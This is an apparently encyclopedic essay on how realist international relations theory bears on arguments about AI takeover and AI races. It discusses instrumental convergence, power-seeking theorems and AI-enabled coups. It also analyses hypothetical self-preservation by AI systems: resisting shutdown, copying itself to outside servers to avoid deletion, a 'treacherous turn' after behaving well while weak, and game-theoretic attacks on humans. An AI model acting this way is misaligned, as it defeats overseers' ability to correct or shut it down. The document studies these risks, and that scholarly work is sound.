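# Realist international relations theory in arguments about AI takeover and AI races

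## Realism, its rivals and the AI takeover argument

Realism is a school of international relations theory that explains world politics by states' competition for power and security. Its dominant modern version, structural realism (or neorealism), attributes that competition to the absence of any authority above states rather than to human nature. Realists developed these ideas to explain wars, alliances and arms races. Much the same reasoning now appears, often without the name, in debates about AI takeover and AI races. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against its will. The worry is usually about misaligned systems, whose goals differ from those their makers intended. In an AI race, states or companies hurry to build advanced AI because they fear that a rival will get there first.

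Writers on both AI takeover and AI races make assumptions about parties who have no common protector, such as that they cannot rely on each other's promises or that any party able to gain power will do so. Realists have long made similar assumptions about states, and critics have attacked those assumptions for nearly as long. Their debate is useful because the participants had to work out which conclusions follow from which assumptions.

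### Anarchy, self-help and balancing

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave structural realism its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). John Mearsheimer, a fellow realist at the University of Chicago, summarises its starting point in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009): states are the key actors in a system with no higher authority, and their main goal is to survive. Realists call this lack of a higher authority anarchy, by which they don't mean disorder. An anarchic system can stay calm for decades, but it has no one who can protect the parties from one another or enforce their agreements.

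People within a state also quarrel bitterly, over first principles as well as interests, but as Mearsheimer (2025) points out in *War and International Politics*, police and similar institutions keep most of those quarrels from turning deadly. Without the police, the same people would quickly find political life far more dangerous. States have no police to call, so each must provide for its own safety, a condition Waltz calls self-help. States can form alliances, but a prudent government does not rely on them for its survival. The United States and China were allies against Japan in 1945 but adversaries by 1950.

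Waltz derives balancing from self-help. A state that sees a rival growing too powerful can build up its own strength (internal balancing) or form a coalition against the rival (external balancing). It could instead join the stronger side for a share of the spoils (bandwagoning), but Waltz thinks this unwise because the stronger side comes out further ahead. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he cites how other states reacted to Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. He thinks good intentions do not exempt a dominant power from balancing, because weaker states worry about its future behaviour even while it acts with restraint.

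Waltz concedes that realists can predict the return of a disrupted balance of power but not its timing, which depends on how particular governments respond. After the Soviet collapse left the United States without an equal, he expected a new balance to form but declined to say when. A prediction without a date is hard to refute, and forecasts of how AI systems will behave have the same problem if they are made on the same basis.

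Waltz relies on selection and does not assume that states are rational, though summaries often get this wrong. States that follow successful practices tend to rise, and those that ignore them decline. Mearsheimer objects that this leaves Waltz unable to explain what any given state will do. Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all made bids for regional dominance that were foolish by Waltz's own logic. The objection has force, but the idea of selection is still useful because competition can produce the same result whether or not anyone calculates it. An AI company that spends heavily on caution might lose its customers to one that does not, so that only incautious companies survive even if nobody planned it.

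### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

Mearsheimer's own version of realism does assume rationality. He set out its premises in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), and because he states them separately they make a convenient checklist:

1. Anarchy: no central authority stands above states.
2. Offensive capability: every state has some means of hurting, and possibly destroying, others.
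3. Uncertain intentions: no state can be certain that another will not use those means against it.
4. Survival: the most basic motive of states is to go on existing as sovereign states.
5. Rationality: states think strategically about how to survive, though they sometimes miscalculate because their information is imperfect.

Mearsheimer stresses that none of these conditions implies aggression by itself, and he describes states' motive as defensive. Competition arises when all five hold together. States then have reason to fear each other, to rely on themselves and to seek more military power than anyone else, because the strongest state is the most likely to survive. Steps that one state takes for its own safety can then make its neighbours less safe, which realists call the security dilemma.

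Realism relies heavily on the assumption that states cannot be certain of each other's intentions, but uncertainty alone does not explain why they fear each other, since people often trust others without being certain of their plans. Mearsheimer's 2025 article adds that people can worry incessantly about violence even when it is unlikely, because the consequences would be so horrible. The argument therefore depends on the size of the possible loss as much as on its probability. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much a state should sacrifice to avoid a given risk, and the answer will differ between a hostile nuclear power and a friendly neighbour with a small army.

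Structural realists disagree about how much power states should want. *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's work in The National Interest, calls the two camps satisficers and maximizers, a distinction borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon. Defensive realists, including Waltz, hold that states seek enough power to be safe and then mostly guard their position, because grabbing more provokes a coalition against them. Offensive realists, led by Mearsheimer, hold that states seek as much power as they can get, and that dominating the system is the safest position. Hans Morgenthau, the best-known exponent of the older classical realism, attributed the struggle for power to a will to power in states themselves, which implies that a world of contented states would in principle be peaceful. Structural realists hold that even contented states may end up competing. In *The Origins of War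 in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz complained that Morgenthau had insisted on the autonomy of politics but never treated international politics as a domain with its own organisation.

These differences matter when people apply the theory to AI. Someone who expects AI systems to want power for its own sake is thinking like a classical realist and needs evidence about what the systems want. Someone who expects them to seize whatever they can because their situation rewards it is closer to offensive realism. A defensive realist with the same facts might expect a cautious system to seek some security and no more.

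### Two rival theories

Realists accept that states cooperate. The superpowers signed arms control agreements during the Cold War, and Germany and the Soviet Union carved up Poland together in 1939. But realists expect cooperation to stay limited, because each state fears that the other will cheat and worries about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival. The two main competing schools dispute this pessimism on different grounds.

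Institutionalism is the liberal theory that rules, monitoring and repeated dealings let self-interested parties cooperate under anarchy. Robert Keohane, whose *After Hegemony* (1984) is the theory's classic statement, accepts most realist premises, including that states are egoists and that no government stands above them. He aims to show, in a phrase that Mearsheimer quotes, that realism's "characteristic pessimism" does not necessarily follow. When two states would both gain from a deal, the main obstacle is usually fear of cheating, and institutions can reduce it by making cheating easier to detect and more damaging to a party that will need further deals. Mearsheimer replies that the theory suits trade better than security, where one successful act of cheating might mean defeat. Waltz adds that strong states create and maintain institutions only while the institutions serve their interests.

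Constructivism is the theory that shared ideas, norms and identities determine what anarchy leads to. Its leading statement is Alexander Wendt's 1992 article *Anarchy Is What States Make of It*. Wendt accepts that states have no common government but denies that self-help follows from this alone. States learn from their past dealings whether to treat each other as enemies, rivals or friends, and what they learn shapes what they want and fear. For decades, American officials have worried more about a handful of North Korean warheads than about Britain's much larger arsenal, and the number of weapons does not explain why. A realist can answer that friendships end and that a prudent state prepares for that. Wendt argues that treating another state as a future enemy helps to make it one, and that treating it differently could lead to a different relationship.

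### The takeover argument and the race argument

People state the case for expecting an AI takeover in many ways. Most versions have roughly this form:

1. Capable agents: developers will build AI systems that pursue goals over long periods, and that equal or surpass people at the activities through which people gain influence, such as planning, research, persuasion and computer intrusion.
2. Misaligned goals: some of these systems will have goals that differ from those their makers intended.
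3. Power as a means: for most such goals, a system does better if it has resources and if nobody can shut it down or alter it, so it has reason to seek power.
4. Opportunity: at some point one or more of these systems will be able to gain power over people and keep it, and will judge the attempt worthwhile.
5. Therefore AI systems will take over.

The premise about power applies instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. The steps do not guarantee the conclusion, since a takeover attempt can fail, and careful proponents assign a probability to each step. A theory of states has little bearing on whether developers will build such systems or what goals training will give them, which are largely engineering questions. Realist ideas can enter where the argument concerns what the systems will do about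 power and when they will see a chance to take it.

The race argument is about the people who build AI. In conversation it often has three lines: the prize is decisive, a rival will go for it, so we must be first. Here "we" can be a state, an alliance or a company. The three lines leave gaps, and a version that supports its conclusion needs at least two more steps:

1. Decisive prize: whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
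2. Determined rival: a rival is able to pursue the prize and will do so whatever we do.
3. No reliable agreement: a deal to slow down would not hold, because one side would later have reason to break it.
4. Worse to lose: a rival's victory would be worse for us than the added danger of hurrying.
5. Therefore we must be first.

The argument for hurrying depends on the words "whatever we do". If the rival is hurrying only because it expects us to hurry, then restraint on our side might change its conduct, and the conclusion no longer follows. The comparison between losing and hurrying also depends on the takeover argument. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on how international rules for AI come about, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) warn that race dynamics like those around nuclear technology might lead states and other actors to overlook safety. If the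 winner of a race has built a misaligned system in its haste, and the takeover argument is sound, then the system holds the prize instead of the winner. Someone who accepts both arguments has to explain why coming first would still be worth it.

### Three relations

The definition of anarchy does not restrict it to states. Poulshock (2019), in *The Foundations of Political Realism*, rewrites realism for any individual or group that acts in concert. His agents spend power to strengthen or damage one another, and a given amount of power does more damage than strengthening. They want to grow, and they also want others to be weak. Poulshock assumes this second preference instead of deriving it from anarchy, and he chose the model's parameter values because they seemed to produce the behaviour he wanted. His model shows that realism can be stated without mentioning states, but it gives no reason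 to think that an AI system would have such preferences. Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, likewise presents the frameworks in his 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, as useful for reasoning about individuals, corporations, states and AI systems. This breadth makes it easy to apply realist premises to a different pair of parties without checking that they still hold. The premises can appear in three relations, and a premise that is true in one may be false in another.

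Realists built their theory to explain relations between states, and the race argument usually applies it to states competing for a new prize. Companies complicate this because, as Tallberg and colleagues observe, multinational firms do much of the development. A government can enforce contracts between two firms in its own country and impose safety rules on both, but an American firm and a Chinese firm have no common government to do this.

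The takeover argument is about the relation between humans and AI systems. Humans made these systems and, at least at first, own the machines they run on. No state is in that position with a rival. Humans are also not a single actor. A system that sought power might find some people willing to help it, just as a foreign power sometimes finds allies inside the country it threatens.

Relations among AI systems get less attention, though they could decide how a takeover attempt ends. If one of many capable systems tried to take control, the others might join it, stand aside or resist. Waltz's balancing logic suggests that they would resist the strongest system, perhaps in coalition with people. That would be only partly reassuring, because states that balance against a common threat have often settled matters afterwards at the expense of the weak, and humanity might be the weak party in a world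 of very capable AI systems.

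## Finding the realist premises in a takeover argument

Few people who write about AI takeover say whether they are relying on realism, and some may never have asked themselves. A reader can usually find out in four steps:

1. Write the argument out as separate premises, and add any that the conclusion needs but the writer left out.
2. Mark each premise as a claim about the agent (its goals and abilities) or about its surroundings (who else is there, who protects whom, and what happens to those who break the rules).
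3. Replace anarchy with effective law. Imagine an authority that protects every party, including the AI system, and that can enforce agreements and stop anyone who tries to seize power.
4. Check whether the conclusion still follows. If it doesn't, work out which part of the law defeated it.

The third step is a substitution test, in which the reader imagines that a common authority exists and checks whether the argument still works. Realists trace the struggle for power to the lack of such an authority, so an argument that still works does not depend on realism. An argument that stops working may or may not be realist, because effective law both protects people and restrains them, and the realist explanation of conflict is mainly about the lack of protection.

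In a town without police, a burglar steals because he wants the goods, and the lack of police only makes stealing easier. A shopkeeper in the same town buys a gun because he is afraid, and he might sell it if the police came back. Mearsheimer describes states' basic motive as defensive, so his states resemble the shopkeeper. If the AI system in a takeover argument resembles the burglar, the argument needs weak policing but not realism. The test is therefore worth running twice, first with the AI system protected but not restrained, and then with it restrained as well.

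Suppose someone claims that an AI system managing a company's investments will secretly copy itself to outside servers. If the reason is that the company plans to delete it next year, a reliable promise to keep it running would remove the motive. If the reason is that more copies would make more money, that promise would change nothing, and only a good chance of getting caught might deter it.

### Two routes to power-seeking

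The two reasons in that example belong to different theories. Instrumental convergence follows from a system's goal, even if the system has no rivals. A system alone on an empty planet, with the task of proving theorems, could still use more energy and more computers. Structural pressure comes from anarchy and applies to any system that aims to stay in existence, whatever its other goals. Such a system might want more computers than it could use if others could destroy it and nobody would protect it.

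People easily confuse instrumental convergence with structural pressure because both involve self-preservation. Under instrumental convergence, a system avoids destruction because it could not pursue its goal afterwards, whether the threat is a flood or an enemy. Under structural pressure, survival is assumed as a goal from the start, and the danger comes from other agents whose intentions are uncertain.

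The right response depends on why a system is gathering power. A believable promise not to attack might restrain a system that fears attack, but it would do little to restrain one that wants the electricity grid for some other purpose.

### Four takeover arguments

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the convergence argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected AI systems with many different goals to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system built to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. Money would be no less useful to this system if it were protected or restrained, though a restrained system would have to earn it. Omohundro says that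 agents can get resources through trade and discovery as well as through theft and fraud, and that legal systems steer people towards the peaceful methods. His case for the drives still holds when the system is protected and restrained, but the prediction that the drives will lead systems to harm people depends on weak enforcement.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard definition of instrumental convergence. It says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and in a wide range of situations. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists the main ones from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014): self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.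 The reference to situations is an easily overlooked claim about the agent's surroundings. For example, money is useful with or without law, but stolen money is much less useful where the police can trace it.

Bostrom's book also describes how a misaligned system might move from something like effective law to anarchy. In what he calls a treacherous turn, the system behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it, and turns on them once it is strong enough to succeed. The system's growing abilities bring about the anarchy that realists take as given.

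Protecting an AI system would remove one of the motives that Bostrom describes, stopping people from interfering with its plans. But a guarantee against interference would also rule out correcting the system, and people would be foolish to give that guarantee if they suspected the system was misaligned.

Carlsmith, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

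1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
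4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, worth more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. The premises about feasibility and alignment mostly concern engineering, and the last one is largely a value judgement. Realism is most relevant to the incentives to deploy. Carlsmith describes developers who cut back on safety to keep their lead, which puts pressure on their rivals to do the same. He points out that drug companies also gain from being first but don't race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation and legal liability prevent it. This comparison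 applies the substitution test to an industry. Effective law would remove much of the pressure from rivals, although developers would still want profits.

Carlsmith illustrates the case of the AI systems themselves with a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. Bob does no harm because his employer pays him and keeps him away from the company's bank account, and because theft carries legal and social penalties. These safeguards might fail if Bob were much better at hacking or avoiding detection. Carlsmith's premises about damage and disempowerment likewise require the systems' abilities to exceed what enforcement can control. Fear plays little part in this, since a promise of safety would not stop Bob from wanting money.

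Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw the bleakest conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have goals that nobody chose. They think that hardly any such goals would leave room for people, and that people would lose a fight against it. Nearly all of these claims concern the agent itself. The superintelligence would also have a security motive, because people left alone might build a rival superintelligence. An authority that reliably prevented this would remove that motive but not the others.

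Legal restraint is harder to fit into the takeover argument, because its proponents assume that AI systems would have abilities far beyond those of any human police force. Someone who hopes law could restrain these systems has to challenge this assumption, perhaps by arguing that other AI systems could do the policing.

In all four arguments, protecting the AI system would remove at most part of its motive, while restraining it would remove most of the danger. Some danger would remain because a system might gain power without breaking any rules, and an authority that only enforced existing law would then have no reason to step in. Bales and colleagues point out that people might hand over power voluntarily, for instance when armed forces let AI systems control drones because the systems are useful. Carlsmith thinks a misaligned system could also gain much of its power by selling valuable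 goods and services.

### An openly realist version

Hendrycks explicitly applies structural realism to AI systems. His five conditions are essentially Mearsheimer's, but he treats the lack of a protector and the aim of survival as the central ones, and he adds that rational parties must also care enough about the future. He thinks each condition could hold for AI systems. For example, hackers could destroy them, and developers often give them long-term goals. He argues that when all five conditions hold, AI systems are in much the same position as nations that seek power for their own security, though he notes that the conditions may not always hold.

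He gives two reasons for the survival condition. The first is instrumental convergence, since a system that no longer exists cannot pursue its goals. The second is selection, much as in Waltz's theory, because systems that preserve themselves and spread will become more common than those that don't. Selection alone could explain power-seeking without assumptions about the systems' other goals.

Hendrycks gives four situations in which an AI system might have no protector:

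- Some systems might operate outside the control of any company or government. They would not necessarily have rights, and they would have to look after their own security.
- Systems involved in crime could not ask the authorities for help without putting themselves at risk, so they might build up power as crime syndicates do.
- Instability might leave a system unprotected, for instance if a competitor destroyed the company that ran it, or if a pandemic or world war broke down public order. Such a system might escape from its servers and spread across the internet.
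- Systems might advise political leaders or help to run armed forces. Hendrycks expects these to seek power for the same reasons that states do.

These situations support his argument to different degrees. A system that escaped from its owners may well lack a protector, but if it escaped on its own initiative, its later lack of protection cannot explain why it left. The same is true of a system that turned to crime by itself, but not of one that criminals put to work. The collapse of public order most closely matches international anarchy, because the system loses its protector through no act of its own.

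The military adviser is different because it serves a state that exists under anarchy. The AI might seek power on that state's behalf, as a loyal general would. That could contribute to an arms race or a war, but it would not lead to an AI takeover unless the AI also had goals of its own.

Hendrycks's structural argument is the only one so far that fails if the AI systems are simply given protection. He concludes that research on transparency might let AI systems check each other's intentions, and that research on control might let them make believable promises not to attack. Better shared defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons would make aggression less rewarding. These defences would help against both greedy and frightened systems, while promises would mainly help with frightened ones.

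He also gives several reasons why seeking power can be irrational. He concedes that if power means the ability to achieve many goals, it is useful almost by definition, but whether it is worth an agent's time and effort to get is a separate question. A household robot sent to fetch a carton of milk quickly would benefit from wealth or political influence, but it could buy the milk long before it acquired either. An agent with ethical limits might refuse the necessary means. A system guarding a database on its own server might even shut itself down if it detected an intruder, switching off the server and trusting its operators to restart it.

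Another of his reasons is that other agents may retaliate by joining forces against one that grabs too much, which is Waltz's balancing logic. As AI systems become more intelligent, so will the systems that might oppose them. Realism therefore gives an AI system reasons for restraint as well as reasons to seek power. Realism supports a prediction of takeover only where the other agents are too weak, too slow or too divided to respond.

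### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), studies an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always acts to maximize its reward over time.

Suppose such an agent faces two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a room where the agent can settle either at a desk or by a window. The agent cares only about where it ends up. Nobody knows its goals, so we give each of the three outcomes a random reward between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent will choose the room two times out of three. If the room had nine places to settle, the agent would choose it nine times out of ten.

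Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it with this formula:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the formula leaves out because the agent can't control it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. E averages over the goals the agent might have, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. In the example, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw between 0 and 1. A place in the two-place room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

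The result does not depend on drawing the rewards at random. Any three different rewards will do, such as 3 for shutdown, 2 for the desk and 1 for the window. There are six ways to distribute these numbers among the three outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome is in the room. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the options behind one door include a copy of the options behind the other, then under certain conditions at least as many arrangements of rewards favour the door with more options as favour the other. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so most arrangements favour avoiding it.

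This example has no rival and nobody who needs protection, so the theorem belongs with instrumental convergence and not with structural realism. The surroundings matter when someone applies the theorem to a real decision, such as whether an AI system will seize a data centre. If nobody could resist, the seizure might open up many options. But if the authorities would respond by switching the system off, the theorem would count in favour of leaving the data centre alone.

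### Objections and replies

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised both the theorems and the informal arguments. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal realisation: certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
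- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Takeover arguments need the claim about catastrophic pursuit, but Bostrom's observation that power is useful for many goals directly supports only the claim about goal realisation. Thorstad writes that although he has many uses for money, it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. In effect, he reverses the substitution test by taking an agent who lives under law and removing the law. He would still hold back because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Whether AI systems will have similar values depends on how developers train them, which realism cannot settle.

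Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection. Most people do not try to start a billion-dollar company, because they would probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He argues that people's restraint depends a lot on their circumstances, including laws and other people's similar capabilities. An AI system that could take power easily would face a different choice. The disagreement is partly about how much human restraint comes from values and how much from circumstances. Both clearly contribute, so we can't tell from the bank or cheque example what an AI system would do.

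Thorstad also doubts that misalignment will be severe enough. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned but would endanger no one. He accepts that training can go wrong in odd ways. One simple agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. But he expects more capable systems to understand their instructions better. He asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because an answer to a hypothetical question may not predict conduct. As Carlsmith points out, a system can also understand what people want without pursuing it for its own sake.

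Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also objects that the theorems often prove something other than what the takeover argument needs, such as that agents will keep their options open or avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Power in their sense is equally useful to an agent with a benign goal, such as saving the whales. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to deal with.

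Thorstad uses a thought experiment to show that counting an agent's options may tell us little about what it will do. The experiment replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there, so people could make dangerous systems safe by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, then the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour.

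He also questions whether the rearranged rewards are relevant to any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would turn him into a mugger, but this does not mean he narrowly avoided becoming one. Neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random. This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, though training might still go wrong in some systematic way.

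Supporters of the theorems can answer some of the criticism. Thorstad complains, among other things, that the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp why they shouldn't. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the results do not require perfectly optimal agents. They extend to many decision procedures that can produce different outcomes when someone changes a setting, including any that rank outcomes by expected utility. The mathematics therefore applies more widely, but it still describes what happens under most settings, so the objection about rearrangement remains.

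Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any final goal can be combined with high intelligence, answers another part of the complaint. If it is right, a system might fully understand morality and not care about it. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reply that a generally intelligent system would reflect on its goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues are unconvinced, because many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way.

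Assuming little about how people design AI systems, Gallow finds some support for instrumental convergence, but only on a few aims: keeping options open, keeping one's present goals and leaving less to chance. Bales and colleagues object that he draws an agent's desires at random from all possible desires, which real developers do not do. They advise both sides to study the goals future systems are most likely to have. This advice seems right, and following it would also answer much of Thorstad's criticism.

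*The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids the problem of counting goals because its argument doesn't depend on an assumption about most goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the system down too early makes success less likely, so the goal itself gives the system a reason to resist shutdown. The paper concedes that knowing the direction of this incentive without its size is not enough to predict what the system will do. The system may have a stronger reason not to resist, such as respect for its operators or fear of what they would do if it resisted.

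### Two common errors

Most of the arguments above start from the usefulness of power, so it is a mistake to call every argument about power-seeking realist. Some writers do rely on realism and say so, as the philosopher Simon Goldstein does. A critic might object that states have often lived in peace without a world government, and that fears of AI takeover therefore rest on a discredited theory. This objection could count against the argument that Hendrycks builds on structural realism. It does not affect Omohundro's argument, because a theorem-proving system would have a use for money even in a peaceful world.

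Carlsmith responds to a similar misunderstanding about evolution. Some sceptics say that people seek power because natural selection favoured it, and that AI systems will not share that history. Carlsmith replies that power helps with many objectives, so a system that plans well will have a reason to seek it whether or not it resembles people.

The opposite mistake is to miss a premise about surroundings because nobody has stated it. This is easy to do with an early mathematical model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which Thorstad analyses in detail. The model divides the universe into regions, one of which contains people. An agent moves resources between regions to get as much as possible of what it values. If it is indifferent to a region and can extract more resources than it spends there, it will strip the region whenever it has a better use for the resources elsewhere.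 If it cares about the region a little, it will still strip it when the gain is large enough.

Thorstad objects that the agent's designers could make it care a great deal about the region where people live, and that the model gives no reason to think they won't. A reader looking for realist premises will also notice that the people in the model have preferences but cannot resist, retaliate or bargain. If they could make the agent lose more than it gained by stripping their region, the result would no longer apply.

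The model assumes something more extreme than anarchy, though anarchy appears nowhere in its equations. Under anarchy there is no authority to call, but the parties can still defend themselves and form alliances, and realists expect them to. Predicting takeover from this model requires the further premise that neither the law nor any combination of people and other AI systems could stop the agent, along with evidence for that premise.

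## Testing whether AI systems answer to a higher authority

Realism explains how parties behave when no authority stands above them, but AI systems today are part of a hierarchy, an order in which some parties command and others have to obey. Companies or governments own the machines the systems run on. Engineers can pause, retrain or delete a model, and the courts would side with the owner against anyone who interfered. Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that, under current law, an AI system is its maker's property however capable it becomes.

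Salib and Goldstein give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which people could turn off instantly if it did not do what they wanted. No state has anything like this power over another.

A realist will reply that law binds only those who cannot overpower it. That is true, but how much it matters depends on how capable a system would have to be, which differs greatly between safeguards. An off switch could fail early because it works only on machines that the owner controls. A system could escape it by copying itself to a computer elsewhere and keeping that computer running. This takes skill at computer intrusion and perhaps some money, but not superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Salib and Goldstein report that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged a model called Mythos too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and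 exploiting security flaws.

For any takeover argument, then, it helps to ask who could stop the AI when it makes its attempt, which may be years away. Governments are the obvious candidates, but people who write about AI often forget them. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* criticises forecasts in which AI companies compete with each other and governments play no active part. In some of these forecasts, the winning company prevents everyone else from building dangerous AI. To do that, the company would need control over every government on Earth, and it is hard to see why governments would allow it. They would have the same reason to resist an AI that tried to take control.

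Even without a fight, people might lose the ability to resist AI systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people control economies and states partly through votes and purchases, and partly because these institutions need human workers. Both kinds of control weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought. A ministry might still have the legal right to switch off an AI system long after its staff had lost the skills to work without it.

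### More like a coup than a war

An AI system that rebelled against this hierarchy would resemble a general planning a coup more than a hostile state, because it would start without the territory, army and taxes that a state relies on in war. It would have to turn its owners' machines and staff against them.

Coup plotters can defeat a state that is far stronger than they are. The research group Forethought points out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided that the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. So although realists usually begin by comparing the strength of the two sides, humanity's greater total strength is weak evidence that an AI's takeover attempt would fail.

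Plotters are vulnerable too, because they need accomplices, any of whom may inform on them. Forethought worries that AI could remove this vulnerability. A small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could develop weapons without human workers who might report the work, or hack robots that the armed forces already use. Forethought is writing about human plotters, but a misaligned system could use the same methods.

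Balancing is a weak defence against a coup, because the victims may not learn of the danger until the day it happens. Governments protect themselves from their own generals by dividing commands, requiring several people to approve an order and watching for disloyalty. Someone who accepts the coup analogy should expect measures like these to protect better than an arms build-up. Realism would become relevant again if an attempt partly succeeded, because a government and an AI that could neither defeat nor trust each other would be in much the same position as two states.

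In *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, Elsner (2025) applies political theory to the inside of an AI system. Elsner expects a practical superintelligence to consist of many agents working together. States are already somewhat like this, since they combine different minds to do things no individual could. The preferences of a state's members also limit what it can do, which is the point of checks and balances and of Hannah Arendt's concept of legitimacy. A president who orders a massacre needs soldiers who will carry it out, and an AI made of many agents might likewise need the cooperation of some that have reason to refuse.

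This check depends on how many decision-makers an action needs, and Elsner warns that computing could reduce the number. The check fails if machines can do the soldiers' work or if all the agents are copies with the same goal. Neither condition requires an AI that is better than people at everything.

The political theorist Daniel Deudney adds an alternative to anarchy and hierarchy called negarchy, an order that rests on mutual restraints (Inoguchi 2008, reviewing Deudney's *Bounding Power*). Deudney draws on the republican tradition, which holds that people are safe when something restrains violence. Distance or a lack of advanced weapons may restrain it, but otherwise people have to build the restraints themselves.

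On this view, a company that could give any order to a powerful and perfectly obedient AI would be dangerous too. A republican would want different people to control the chips, the electricity and the off switches. Inoguchi objects that Deudney does not make clear how the world could reach such an order without much violence. Anyone who tried to divide control over AI between rival states would face the same difficulty.

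Divided control also requires overseers who can judge what the AI is doing. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligence with a limited governing role. A legislature can delegate power to a central bank because it can assess the bank's performance and take the power back. A superintelligence might reverse this relationship, because it would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood it. Rost finds that checks that work independently when the gap in ability is moderate begin to fail together when it is radical, because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight. Three inspectors who cannot follow an AI's plans are not much better than one, because they might not know when to cut the power even if they still could.

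### The game of attack or ignore

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that today's hierarchy could itself lead to conflict. The law makes an AI system obey but lets its owner delete it or change its goals at any time, with help from the police if necessary. The system's survival is therefore no better protected than it would be under anarchy.

Salib and Goldstein call this a state of nature and analyse it as a game between humanity and a misaligned AI. Each player can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by trying to stop people permanently from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein assume an AI of moderate power, by which they mean roughly human-level abilities with wide margins either way. People could reliably control a weaker system, and a much stronger one would have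 little to fear from them. The payoffs are in arbitrary units:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of moves from which neither side can gain by changing its own move.

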